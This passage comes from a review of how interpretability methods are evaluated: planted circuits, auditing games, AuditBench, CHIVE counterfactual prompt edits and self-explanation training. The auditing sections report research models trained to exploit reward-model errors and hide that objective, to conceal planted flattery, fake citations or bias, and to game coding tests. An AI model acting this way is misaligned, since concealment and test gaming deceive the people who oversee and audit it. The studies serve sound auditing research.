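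Unlike trained networks, compiled networks have mostly zero weights and activations, and their features don't overlap. Lindner and colleagues made them somewhat more realistic by training a single matrix to compress the variables into fewer dimensions while keeping the output and each layer's results close to the original. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. However, compression doesn't change the network's structure, so any parts that were unused before remain unused.

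### Training a network around a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) used compiled networks as templates for training new ones. The benchmark contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow compiled programs and one follows a simplified version of the IOI circuit. GPT-4 wrote 26 of the programs, but the benchmark doesn't depend on GPT-4's judgment, because the compiler fixes what each program computes.

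The new networks have up to four attention heads per layer, while the compiled ones usually have one or two. The researchers assign each part of the compiled network to a part of the new one, which leaves some heads outside the circuit. Training then uses interchange interventions, the activation swaps from causal abstraction. Let b be a base input, s a source input and y(b) the correct answer for b. Training minimises three losses:

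- L(match) compares the algorithm's output on b, after one of its variables takes its value from s, with the new network's output after the corresponding swap.
- L(strict) compares y(b) with the new network's output on b after a component outside the circuit takes its activation from s.
- L(behaviour) compares y(b) with the new network's ordinary output on b.

In the 16 networks that Gupta and colleagues evaluated most closely, the first and third losses have a weight of 1, and L(strict) has a weight between 0.4 and 10, depending on the task.

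Gupta and colleagues call their method strict interchange intervention training (SIIT). An earlier method, interchange intervention training, had no L(strict), so it never intervened on components outside the circuit. Gupta and colleagues describe a network with three units that should compute 3x + 2 in only one of them. Suppose that unit A holds 3x + 2, that B and C both hold x, and that the output is A + B − C (these contents are invented). On an input of 1, the output is 5 + 1 − 1 = 5. Copying A from a run on 4 gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as the algorithm predicts, so L(match) is zero. But copying B from the same run gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8, and L(strict) penalises this change because B is supposed to have no effect.

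### Checking that the circuit is there

Gupta and colleagues trained the 16 main networks until, on validation data, every swap inside the circuit had the effect that the algorithm predicted and no swap outside it changed the answer. They then swapped single components on test data and counted how often the answer changed. Swapping a component inside the circuit usually changed the answer every time, while swapping one outside rarely did, and the most influential outside component changed it 9% of the time. In networks trained without L(strict), several components outside the circuit had large effects.

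These checks used the same kind of swap as the training, so Gupta and colleagues also tried other ablations. Replacing single components outside the circuit with their averages had almost no effect. Zero ablation had larger effects. In one network, zeroing a component outside the circuit changed the answer 75% of the time in the median case. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the planted circuits may not be entirely true, but note that many researchers consider zero ablation unreliable.

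A harder test is to replace everything outside the circuit at once. With mean ablation, the 14 networks that output categories were right between 63% and 100% of the time. Of the two that output numbers, one was right 53% of the time. The other, which computes the fraction of "x" characters, was never right, meaning within 0.05 of its original answer. With a margin of 0.25, it was right 84% of the time, but that margin is generous for a fraction between 0 and 1.

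Gupta and colleagues attribute these drops to activations beyond their normal range, a problem natural networks would also have. They may be right, but if the components outside the circuit contributed only a constant, replacing them with their averages would have changed nothing. L(strict) originally altered one of these components at a time, so others could learn to compensate, like the Backup Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small. For the networks added later, the researchers swapped a random half of the components outside the circuit together to discourage such backups.

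The planted circuit is thus well supported for single swaps and less so for other interventions. It can also include unnecessary components. In a network that copies its input, one component inside the circuit had essentially no effect, so a method that left it out would lose points for an omission that seems correct.

### Which methods recovered the circuits

Gupta and colleagues tested five methods for finding circuits automatically. Each method can rank a network's connections by importance, and its score is the AUROC of that ranking, with the planted connections as the positive examples. Computing the score requires only the ranking and the list of planted connections, so it doesn't depend on a language model's judgment.

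The table compares the other methods with ACDC, which removes unimportant connections one at a time. The third column gives the probability that a randomly drawn ACDC score is higher than a randomly drawn score for the other method, where the scores are AUROCs on the 16 networks.

| Method | How it finds important parts | Probability that ACDC scores higher | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching (EAP) | Uses gradients, the rates at which small changes affect the output, to estimate every connection's effect at once | 91% | 0.00006 |
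| Node subnetwork probing | Learns which components the network can do without | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | Averages gradients over several steps between two inputs | 56% | 0.10 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | Learns which connections the network can do without | 54% | 0.03 |

Earlier comparisons mostly used circuits that people had found by hand, and they could not clearly separate ACDC from subnetwork probing. Tests on the planted circuits separated ACDC from the node version of subnetwork probing. Gupta and colleagues also describe ACDC as substantially better than the edge version, but 54% is close to an even chance.

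EAP's poor result is probably partly due to how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients were very small, possibly because training had continued until the networks passed every swap. EAP relies on gradients, so such small ones would give it little information. It might not score as poorly on a network trained the ordinary way.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

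*MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), compares more methods on larger models. One track tests methods for finding circuits in GPT-2 small and three newer models of up to 8 billion parameters, on IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question. None of these four models has a known circuit, but the track also includes a fifth model in which the researchers planted a circuit for IOI, in the style of InterpBench.

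For the natural models, the benchmark measures faithfulness instead. It scores circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, and combines the results into a circuit-model distance:

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

Here f(k) is the faithfulness of the circuit that keeps a fraction k of the connections. A CMD of 0 is best and means that circuits of every size reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. CMD penalises a circuit that outperforms the full model as much as one that falls short by the same amount.

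| Method | AUROC, planted circuit (higher is better) | CMD, GPT-2 small (lower is better) | CMD, Qwen 2.5 0.5B (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Activation patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP, values from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| EAP with gradients integrated over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
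| EAP with gradients integrated over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Uniform gradient sampling, which learns a mask | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The natural results in the table are all for IOI, so every column covers the same task. EAP with gradients integrated over activations does well in all three. Activation patching, which measures each connection's effect exactly, is the best method on GPT-2 small but worse than random on the planted circuit. Its AUROC of 0.28 there means that it tended to rank the planted connections below the others.

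Mueller and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. They used fewer examples for activation patching because it is slow, and the method tests each connection separately, which may poorly predict the effect of removing several together. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that when two connections feed the same component, the effect of changing both can differ from the sum of their separate effects. For small changes, the difference is approximately Δ₁ᵀQΔ₂, where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the two changes and Q describes how the score curves around the component's normal input.

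The comparison between columns is also flawed because AUROC and CMD measure different things. CMD measures how the output changes when connections are ablated, which is close to what activation patching measures directly. The disagreement could therefore come from the metrics rather than the networks. The planted column also rests on a single network, where the random rankings averaged 0.44 instead of the expected 0.5, so small differences in that column mean little.

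The benchmark's second track, which has no planted answers, tests how well methods can locate a variable from a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in two-digit addition. It scores most of them by interchange intervention accuracy. Distributed alignment search did best overall, while SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. For the carried 1, every method performed at chance on Gemma 2 2B. Mueller and colleagues can't tell whether the methods missed the variable or the model doesn't have one, a question that planting the variable would settle.

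### Learning from planted circuits

Tan and colleagues trained a graph neural network, which works on networks of connected items, to predict which connections in a transformer belong to a circuit. They trained it on 25 transformers with planted circuits and then used it to rank the connections of 16 others. Its median AUROC was 0.946, and half of the scores fell between 0.841 and 0.980. Preventing the connections from exchanging information lowered the median only to 0.926. A second method, fitted to each transformer separately without using any correct circuits, reached 0.950.

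While preparing their data, Tan and colleagues found that many InterpBench networks have the same circuit. They started with 84 of the 86 networks, leaving out the two for IOI. One was defective as released, and 48 had the same circuit as one of eight others once the researchers expressed all the circuits in the benchmark's standard form. That leaves 35 working networks with distinct circuits, so a method's average over the whole collection could depend heavily on a few repeated circuits.

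The researchers tried to plant circuits from 30 more programs. For 21 of them, the trained network failed to reproduce the program on new inputs, and another program took too long to compile. The remaining eight went into the benchmark. Planted benchmarks therefore contain only mechanisms that the training procedure can produce, and these may be easier to find than others.

A learned predictor could also pick up traces of the planting procedure, such as unusually small gradients. Testing on the 16 transformers would not reveal this, because researchers had planted their circuits the same way. Tan and colleagues limit their conclusions to networks with planted circuits and recommend testing larger, natural models next.

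### Functions with known descriptions

A ranking of connections doesn't describe what the components do. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark for descriptions, with more than 2,000 functions that an explainer can run on any input but can't see inside. The functions calculate with numbers, edit words, score how closely a word relates to a concept, or give facts such as a country's capital. Many have a complication, such as noise or a range of inputs on which the usual rule fails.

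The researchers know the number and word functions exactly because they are computer code. The concept and fact functions come from a language model, Vicuna-13B, which follows a known written instruction, but their behaviour depends on how Vicuna interprets it. To check this, people listed ten words for each of 140 concepts. Vicuna gave these words an average score of 0.85, compared with 0.08 for words from other concepts. Scores for individual words can still be doubtful. The function for "road transport" gave "bus" 0.98, "scooter" 0.54 and "bicycle" 0.41, so "motor vehicles" might describe its behaviour better than the official answer does.

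The benchmark scores explanations written as code by running them and comparing the results with the real function's. For explanations in words, a judge chooses which of three examples fits the description. One example comes from the function and two come from other functions, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The judge is another copy of Vicuna, which the researchers trained for this task. They report that it matched correct descriptions to examples more accurately than GPT-4 did, and that its choices correlated highly with people's.

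GPT-4's success rate on the word functions was 23% when it wrote code and 82% when it wrote descriptions. Part of the gap may come from cases where GPT-4 understood the rule but wrote faulty code. But Schwettmann and colleagues say the judge's test is also more forgiving of vague or slightly wrong descriptions. One function in the benchmark reverses a word and changes a letter, turning "apple" into "flppa". Suppose an explainer notices only the reversal, and the judge must choose between "flppa" and two alternatives invented for this example, "APPLE" and "bpple". The description "reverses the word" would still lead the judge to the right choice, but code that only reversed words would fail every exact comparison.

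Explanations in words therefore still require judgment, even when the right answer is known. The examples limit the judge's freedom, since one choice is correct whatever the judge thinks of the description. A high score means more when the examples are harder. Alternatives that differ from the function by one letter would be a harder test of the description in the example.

FIND's functions also have no internal parts to explain, so the benchmark tests only whether an explainer can infer a rule from inputs and outputs. Even the best agent in the study failed to adequately describe 48% of the functions. It often captured the general rule but missed exceptions.

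### From planted circuits to natural ones

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find the circuits in their benchmark will not work on large language models either, because the benchmark's networks are small and each does one task. This is a good argument if the planted circuits are easier to find in every respect, but they may not be. EAP struggled with gradients that were probably small because of the training procedure, and activation patching did worse than random on a planted circuit but did best on GPT-2 small. A failure does discredit a method for similar networks, but researchers would need to know why it failed before concluding that it would also fail on natural models.

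*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports continuing concern that success on synthetic benchmarks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers. Gupta and colleagues found one reason for this concern when they applied the same test, swapping one component and counting changed answers, to their planted IOI network and to GPT-2 small.

| Network | Components in the circuit | Components outside it |
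|---|---|---|
| Planted IOI circuit | 99% (median) | At most 0.1% |
| GPT-2 small, published IOI circuit | 2.8% (average) | 0.9% (average) |

The GPT-2 small figures leave out the first neuron block, since the original IOI study did not settle whether it belongs to the circuit. Some of the other components outside the published circuit had larger effects than some inside it. In the network with the planted circuit, a method only has to separate very large effects from almost none. The effects in GPT-2 small are small and overlap, either because the mechanism is spread out and has backups or because the published circuit is wrong. A method could therefore score perfectly on the planted circuit and still not be much use on GPT-2 small.

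The argument for semi-synthetic networks is that they resemble trained networks much more than compiled ones do. For the program that computes fractions of "x", Gupta and colleagues compared the weight distributions of the compiled and SIIT networks with that of a network trained normally on the same task. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions, was 6.87 for the compiled network and 0.16 for the SIIT network. They also ran ACDC on all three kinds of network, ablated what it rejected at various thresholds, and measured the remaining accuracy. Averaged over five tasks, these accuracies had a correlation of 0.80 between SIIT and normally trained networks and 0.57 between compiled and normally trained ones.

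This evidence supports a modest generalisation from a network with a planted circuit to a small network that learned the same task without one. A language model does thousands of tasks with the same components, and its features overlap. Similar weight histograms don't show that it organises its computation in the same way. Gupta and colleagues list the simplicity of their networks as a limitation, and they did not evaluate sparse autoencoders because networks with so few features would not test them properly.

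L(strict) may also create a trade-off. The networks trained without it were slightly closer to normal ones on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Gupta and colleagues consider the differences too small to support a claim, but forcing every component outside the planted circuit to be irrelevant could plausibly make a network less natural. The same constraint gives researchers grounds for calling that circuit the right answer. Without it, a method might be penalized for finding a real mechanism that nobody had planted.

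Researchers could narrow the gap by making planted networks harder to interpret in controlled ways. Gupta and colleagues suggest putting many circuits in one network and planting variables in directions within an activation instead of in whole heads. Researchers could also add backups. If a method's scores stayed high as each complication was added, its results on natural models would deserve more confidence. If the scores fell sharply when two circuits shared a head, researchers would know to check for shared heads in GPT-2 small before trusting the method there.

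When a method's answer is a set of connections, researchers can score it against the planted circuit without any model judgment, and anyone with the network can repeat the calculation. Trusting the method on a language model because of that score still requires assuming that the model's mechanisms resemble the planted ones in the ways that matter to the method. Nobody can check that assumption directly without already knowing the model's mechanisms.

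## Planted behaviours and counterfactual prompts

Besides planting circuits in small networks, researchers plant behaviours in full-sized language models and test whether investigators can discover them. The correct answer describes what the model does rather than which components are responsible. This is closer to a real audit, in which auditors look for harmful behaviour that the model's developers missed. In a newer kind of test, researchers plant nothing and instead measure which changes to the prompt stop an odd behaviour that the model already shows.

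### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group trains a model to do something undesirable, and investigators who don't know what it is try to find out. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known example. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings and makes systematic mistakes. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to get high scores from its reward model, even where those scores were mistaken, and to conceal this objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human investigators identified the objective. The teams' techniques included SAEs, whose active features pointed to the objective.

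The researchers chose the objective themselves, so they knew the right answer without asking a model. But games with human players are hard to repeat, because a team that has learned the answer can't play the same game again with a different tool.

AuditBench replaces the human teams with a language model. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, covering 14 behaviours such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in some models by training on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and in others by training on 40,000 synthetic documents that described it, such as reports of fictional evaluations in which it appeared. Many of the resulting models disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them further to conceal it. They trained some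 only on examples of good concealment and others with a method called KTO, which also penalised disclosure.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each tool.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
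| None | 35.5% | – |
| Text completion, with a second model writing many inputs | 58.0% | +22.5 |
| Having the target write the user's messages, with a second model writing many inputs | 53.2% | +17.7 |
| Supplying the start of the target's answer, with a second model writing many inputs | 51.6% | +16.1 |
| The same three techniques, with the investigator writing the inputs | 34.5–35.0% | −1.0 to −0.5 |
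| Reports from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% | −4.6 |
| Steering the activations towards honesty | 22.3% | −13.2 |

Tools that use the model's internals helped only on models trained in certain ways. Sheshadri and colleagues tested five, including SAEs, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. On models trained on documents and given the weaker concealment training, the five tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models trained on conversations with the same concealment training, they made little difference. On the models trained with KTO, they lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points.

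A tool can also provide relevant evidence that the investigator fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. Its SAE features included ones related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator responded with generic questions about puzzles. The evidence did help in other cases. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs without extra tools, 8 with SAEs and 14 with activation oracles.

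Claude Sonnet 4.5 grades the guesses by comparing them with a description of the planted behaviour, so the scoring still uses model judgment, but only to match a guess to a known answer. Allowing ten guesses makes the game more lenient, which affects the success rates more than the comparisons between tools. The investigator also knows that the researchers planted a behaviour, an advantage that an auditor of an ordinary model would not have.

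Training may change a model in ways that the description of the planted behaviour doesn't cover. Sheshadri and colleagues scanned 11,060 transcripts from an early version of the benchmark and found that some models kept inventing replies from the user. A mistake in the KTO training data had caused this. An investigator who correctly reported the behaviour would have been marked wrong on the benchmark. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated the experiments.

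### Traces left by narrow training

A planted behaviour may be easier to find than a natural one because of how researchers plant it. They usually take a finished model and train it further on a narrow set of texts about the behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, compared models before and after this training on 10,000 pieces of unrelated text. For each of the first five token positions, they calculated

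δ(j) = average of [h(j) after training − h(j) before training]

where h(j) is the activation at position j in a middle layer. If the training had affected only the behaviour's own subject, δ(j) should contain little about that subject when the text is about something else.

δ(j) often revealed a lot about the training. For a model that had learned false facts about baking cakes, translating δ(j) into tokens gave words such as "culinary". Adding δ(j) to the activations of a model trained to love cats made it answer a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with text about cat coffee. GPT-5, acting as investigator, identified the general subject of the training more than twice as well with this evidence as with chat alone, and did over 30 times better on specific details. Another language model graded GPT-5's descriptions, but a comparison of text embeddings also showed that the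 steered text resembled the training data.

Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from a form of overfitting. If every training example concerns cakes, a constant push towards cakes lowers the loss on all of them, and the model has no examples from which to learn when to stop. Removing the push made the models worse on their training data and better on unrelated text, as expected if they had overfitted. Mixing ordinary text into the training data mostly removed the traces but sometimes also weakened the planted behaviour.

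That side effect makes comparisons difficult, since a weaker behaviour is harder to find regardless of the training method. In *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues therefore adjusted the training so that different methods produced each behaviour about equally often. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) They planted three harmless behaviours in two models of about a billion parameters: the false cake facts, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

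One of their seven training methods was meant to be more realistic. OLMo 2, one of the two models, has public training data, so the researchers could alter part of that data and repeat a late stage of training. The result approximates a model that acquired the behaviour during normal development. They also used distillation, training fresh models on the responses of models that already had the behaviour.

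The training method strongly affected how easily activation oracles, steering and two methods of translating activations into tokens could detect a behaviour, even when the models showed it equally often. The more realistic method often made detection harder, and distillation usually made it much harder. Otherwise, no training method made detection consistently easy or hard across behaviours, models and detection tools. A tool's success rate on planted behaviours therefore depends partly on how they were planted. Nobody knows which kind of planted behaviour most resembles natural ones, so the results on distilled models don't settle how well the tools would work on natural behaviours.

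### Explaining behaviour that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoid this problem by studying behaviour that arose in ordinary training. Nobody knows the true cause of this behaviour in advance, so they evaluate an explanation by its counterfactual simulatability, which is how much it helps someone predict what the model would do if the input were different. They can then check the predictions by changing the input.

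Their pipeline, published in August 2026, is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits. It has four steps:

1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. It answers each prompt 30 times.
2. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the responses and picks out unexpected behaviour that occurs at least 30% of the time. It also writes a yes-or-no question for recognising the behaviour in a single response.
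3. Claude investigates the cause by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. After each edit, the target produces 30 new responses.
4. A judge rates how well the experiments support Claude's explanation, and only well-supported investigations remain in the evaluation data.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies "max" by a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, rounds down, and adds "min". When "max" is 10 and "min" is 2, it returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9. Claude suspected that the names "max" and "min" were misleading Gemma.

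| Change to the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| None | 87% (26 of 30) |
| Rename the parameters "a" and "b" | 3% (1 of 30) |
| Rename them "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |
| Remove all the surrounding code | 93% |

Renaming the parameters nearly eliminated the error, but removing the rest of the program did not. Names that suggest limits, such as "upper" and "lower", still caused many errors. Together, these results support the explanation better than the first edit alone would, because they rule out the possibility that just any change to the function helps.

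To test how well others can predict such results, Karvonen and colleagues turn the experiments into claims that a given edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 points. They count a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and discard those in between. Renaming the parameters "a" and "b" therefore gives a true claim, and adding the comment gives a false one. The claim about the "upper" and "lower" edit is discarded because that edit changed the rate by 30 points.

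The gap between the thresholds makes it unlikely that chance will produce a wrong label. When two rates are near 50% and each comes from 30 responses, the standard error of their difference is √(0.25/30 + 0.25/30), or about 13 points, so a measured change of 50 points is nearly four standard errors. The false claims are hard to dismiss because each is based on a hypothesis that Claude considered worth testing.

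The same method can test the reasons a model gives. Qwen3-8B, writing out its reasoning, had to choose two shows from a list of 14 for a short story. When *Phineas and Ferb* came first in the list, the model chose it in all 30 responses and said that the show was a big hit, but it chose the show in only 4 of 30 responses when it came last.

### Whether reading activations helps

Karvonen and colleagues used these claims to test three tools that had helped in earlier auditing games: activation oracles, SAEs and NLAs, which describe an activation in words. The predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and a claim, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In some runs it could also call one of the tools up to five times. The researchers repeated the test with two other predictors. The table gives each predictor's AUROC on 1,294 claims about Gemma. Before the last filters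 were applied, half the claims were true.

| What the predictor could use | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| Activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved on the transcript, and two of them made Gemini considerably worse. The result was the same for Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning. Changing the number of tool calls or token positions didn't help, and neither did having Claude Fable 5 optimise the prompts and settings overnight.

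The tools did affect the predictor's answers. NLA explanations reversed its answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, usually to a prediction that the edit would have no effect. Accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

For example, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc" that the user had never mentioned. The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of a different tool. With only the transcript, Claude identified this and correctly predicted that changing the default would change the behaviour. With the NLA's explanations, which mentioned famous streamers, Claude wrongly concluded that the name had come from Gemma rather than the prompt, because xqc is a famous streamer.

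Karvonen and colleagues' main explanation is that the tools describe concepts but rarely how they are related. For a claim that X causes Y, the explanations usually mention both X and Y. But a language-model judge, checked against a manual review, found NLA explanations stating the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer clues were common, but adding them to a prediction based on the transcript raised its AUROC by only 0.001.

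This may also explain why the tools had done better in auditing games. A planted secret appears in the activations as a concept that is missing from the conversation, so an investigator can look for whatever seems out of place. In one game, activation oracles revealed a model's secret word this way. Since the text didn't contain the word, the oracles must have got it from somewhere else, which answers the objection that such tools only repeat the text. In CHIVE, the cause is usually in the prompt, where the predictor can already see it, but the predictor needs to know which of many visible details matters.

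The comparison did not include tools that intervene, such as steering and activation patching. The label for each claim is the result of an intervention on the prompt, so a predictor that could edit the prompt would just run the experiment. Karvonen and colleagues argue that changing the activations could come close to running it too. The result is therefore not evidence against patching. It also doesn't show that activations lack the missing causal information, because better tools might extract it.

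The experiment leaves out the questions auditors most want these tools to answer. Anyone who can run Gemma can rename two parameters and see what happens without an NLA, but they can't delete a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested from the prompt. Karvonen and colleagues treat their evaluation as a proxy for such cases and failure on it as a bad sign, which is reasonable if the two kinds of question require similar abilities. But an unspoken suspicion might be more like a planted secret than a misleading parameter name, since it too could appear as a concept that is missing from the text.

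A defender of NLAs could also reply that NLAs are meant to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues took four published cases in which an NLA had led researchers to a cause, including the English prompts that received Russian answers. They described each behaviour to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses at the cause. For every combination of case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts, and usually in every attempt. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, so they may have accidentally included hints. Even so, an NLA's suggestion is more useful if a model can't guess it from the behaviour alone, and future case studies could easily check whether a model can.

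### Where models remain in CHIVE

Karvonen and colleagues say their labels are valid regardless of the investigator's ability, because they come from resampled responses instead of the investigator's opinion. This is true in that the evaluation does not use Claude's explanations as labels, but another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides whether each response shows the behaviour.

| Step of the check | What a language model does |
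|---|---|
| Proposing a claim | Picks out unexpected behaviour and suggests causes |
| Turning it into a test | Edits the prompt and writes the question that defines the behaviour |
| Choosing the test inputs | Selects experiments and filters out vague, unreliable or confounded ones |
| Scoring the outcome | Answers the question for each response |
| Drawing a conclusion | Writes an explanation and rates how well the experiments support it |

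Random scoring errors would leave the researchers with fewer usable claims but would not create large effects. Suppose that Sonnet misclassifies 10% of the responses that show the behaviour and 10% of those that don't. If the true rate is p, the measured rate is 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p), or 0.1 + 0.8p. Every difference between two rates then shrinks by a fifth, so a measured change of 50 points would mean a true change of 62.5 points.

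Errors that depend on the edit are more serious. Sonnet answers the same question before and after each edit, which in the Gemma case is whether the response treats "max" as the upper end of the range. After the edit there is no parameter called "max", so a judge that reads the question literally could answer no even if Gemma made the same mistake with "a". The 57% rate for "upper" and "lower" suggests that Sonnet did recognise the mistake under other names. A person could find out by reading the 30 responses, which the researchers have released. Checking a sample this way would be a better safeguard than asking another model.

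The choice of behaviours depends even more on Claude, because it can only flag what it rates as surprising. If Claude and the target model share an undesirable behaviour, it may never enter the data. The filters are a smaller concern. One keeps only explanations that a judge rates as concrete, which might favour cases that are easy to predict from the transcript, but the tools did not help on the full set of 4,433 unfiltered claims either.

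Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *Necessary or Sufficient?*, removed the language-model judge from scoring by restricting the answers the model could give. In one task, a model read a fictional client's profile, chose one of 13 financial advisors, and named the three facts about the client that most influenced its choice. The researchers then changed one fact at a time and counted how often the choice changed, to measure whether the fact was necessary. They also hid the other 17 facts and counted how often the choice stayed the same, to measure whether it was sufficient. Because the advisors' names came from a fixed list, a program could check whether the choice had changed.

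Across eight Claude, GPT and Gemini models, the order in which a model listed its three facts had an average rank correlation of about 0.35 with either measure. In 58% of responses, at least one fact the model left out scored higher than the weakest one it named. In a second task, rating the risk of a prompt, this happened in 26% of responses for necessity and 9% for sufficiency. Part of the difference may be due to the number of alternatives. Each client profile had 15 unnamed facts that could outscore the weakest named one, while each prompt had only three or four risky elements, named or unnamed.

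The explanations therefore contained some information but often missed an important factor. Claude wrote the material for the second task, and the researchers reviewed a sample from both tasks by hand. Scoring without a judge works only when the answers come from a short list and the researchers can name the possible causes beforehand. CHIVE needs a judge because it studies open-ended responses and causes that nobody listed.

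### Training on measured outcomes

Experiments that can show which explanations are wrong can also provide training data. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo and colleagues, November 2025) trained models to answer three kinds of question about a target model.

| Question | Source of the correct answer |
|---|---|
| What kind of input activates this feature? | A label that scores well with a language-model simulator |
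| What happens to the output if this activation is replaced by one from another prompt? | The result of activation patching |
| Would the answer change without the hint in the prompt? | The result of removing the hint |

For the first question, the explainer learns to reproduce labels that another model wrote, including any errors. The answers to the other two come from measurements. For example, the researchers ran a model on "Paris is the capital of", patched in activations from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded whether the output changed and what it became. Anyone with the target model can check the predictions of an explainer trained on such results.

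Models generally explained themselves better than they explained other models. Li, Guo and colleagues attribute this partly to privileged access, meaning that a model can use information about its own internals that an outside observer lacks. The pattern was weaker with hints, where Qwen models were better explainers overall, but each model still had an advantage when explaining itself.

Karvonen and colleagues trained on CHIVE's experiments instead. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a certain edit would have changed its behaviour, with the measured result as the correct answer. After tens of thousands of examples, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B predicted the results of new experiments about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from the same transcripts. The training also carried over to a new task, in which the user gave an opinion on a moral dispute and the model had to say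 whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B answered yes every time. Afterwards it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion mattered and 9% of the cases where it didn't.

This is weak evidence of self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B, it predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the reverse was also true. They aren't sure why Li, Guo and colleagues found an advantage for self-prediction with the same pair of models. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more data to emerge when the questions are so varied.

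Training models to write full explanations worked less well. Karvonen and colleagues used reports of the investigations as training examples. Claude had written the reports about Qwen3-8B, while Qwen3.5-397B had investigated itself. They then gave the trained models' explanations to other models, which had to predict the results of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described specific effects and were often wrong. Unlike a yes-or-no prediction, which has one measured answer, the reports used for training may cite a correct experiment but misinterpret the cause of its result.

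The training might help against dishonesty if it penalised false reports, but only on the kinds of question it covers. A model could learn to predict the effects of parameter names and hints accurately and still misreport a hidden objective that none of the prompt edits in the training data involved.

### Predicting behaviour without knowing the mechanism

Predicting a model's behaviour accurately doesn't require knowledge of how the model works internally. Claude predicted the effects of edits on Gemma fairly well without seeing any of Gemma's activations, perhaps because it has learned how language models tend to behave. Karvonen and colleagues define an explanation as a claim about behaviour and don't present theirs as accounts of internal computation.

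For example, the experiments provide strong evidence that the parameter names "max" and "min" cause Gemma's error, which is all someone needs to know to avoid it, but they don't show how the names cause it. Gemma might recall a standard description of functions with these parameters, or it might work out the right range and then override it. Gemma often traces the arithmetic correctly before stating the wrong range, which fits the second possibility but doesn't exclude the first. Renaming the parameters should help in either case, so to tell the two apart, researchers would have to intervene inside Gemma, for instance by patching activations from the "a" and "b" prompt into the original at different layers and token positions.

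## Mechanisms verified by people or by proof

Nobody knows how the names "max" and "min" lead Gemma to the wrong range. For a few much smaller networks, researchers have described the mechanism precisely enough to write it as a formula and compare the formula with the weights. They have made most of these comparisons by hand, and in some cases have also turned an explanation into a mathematical proof about the network.

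### Adding numbers on a circle

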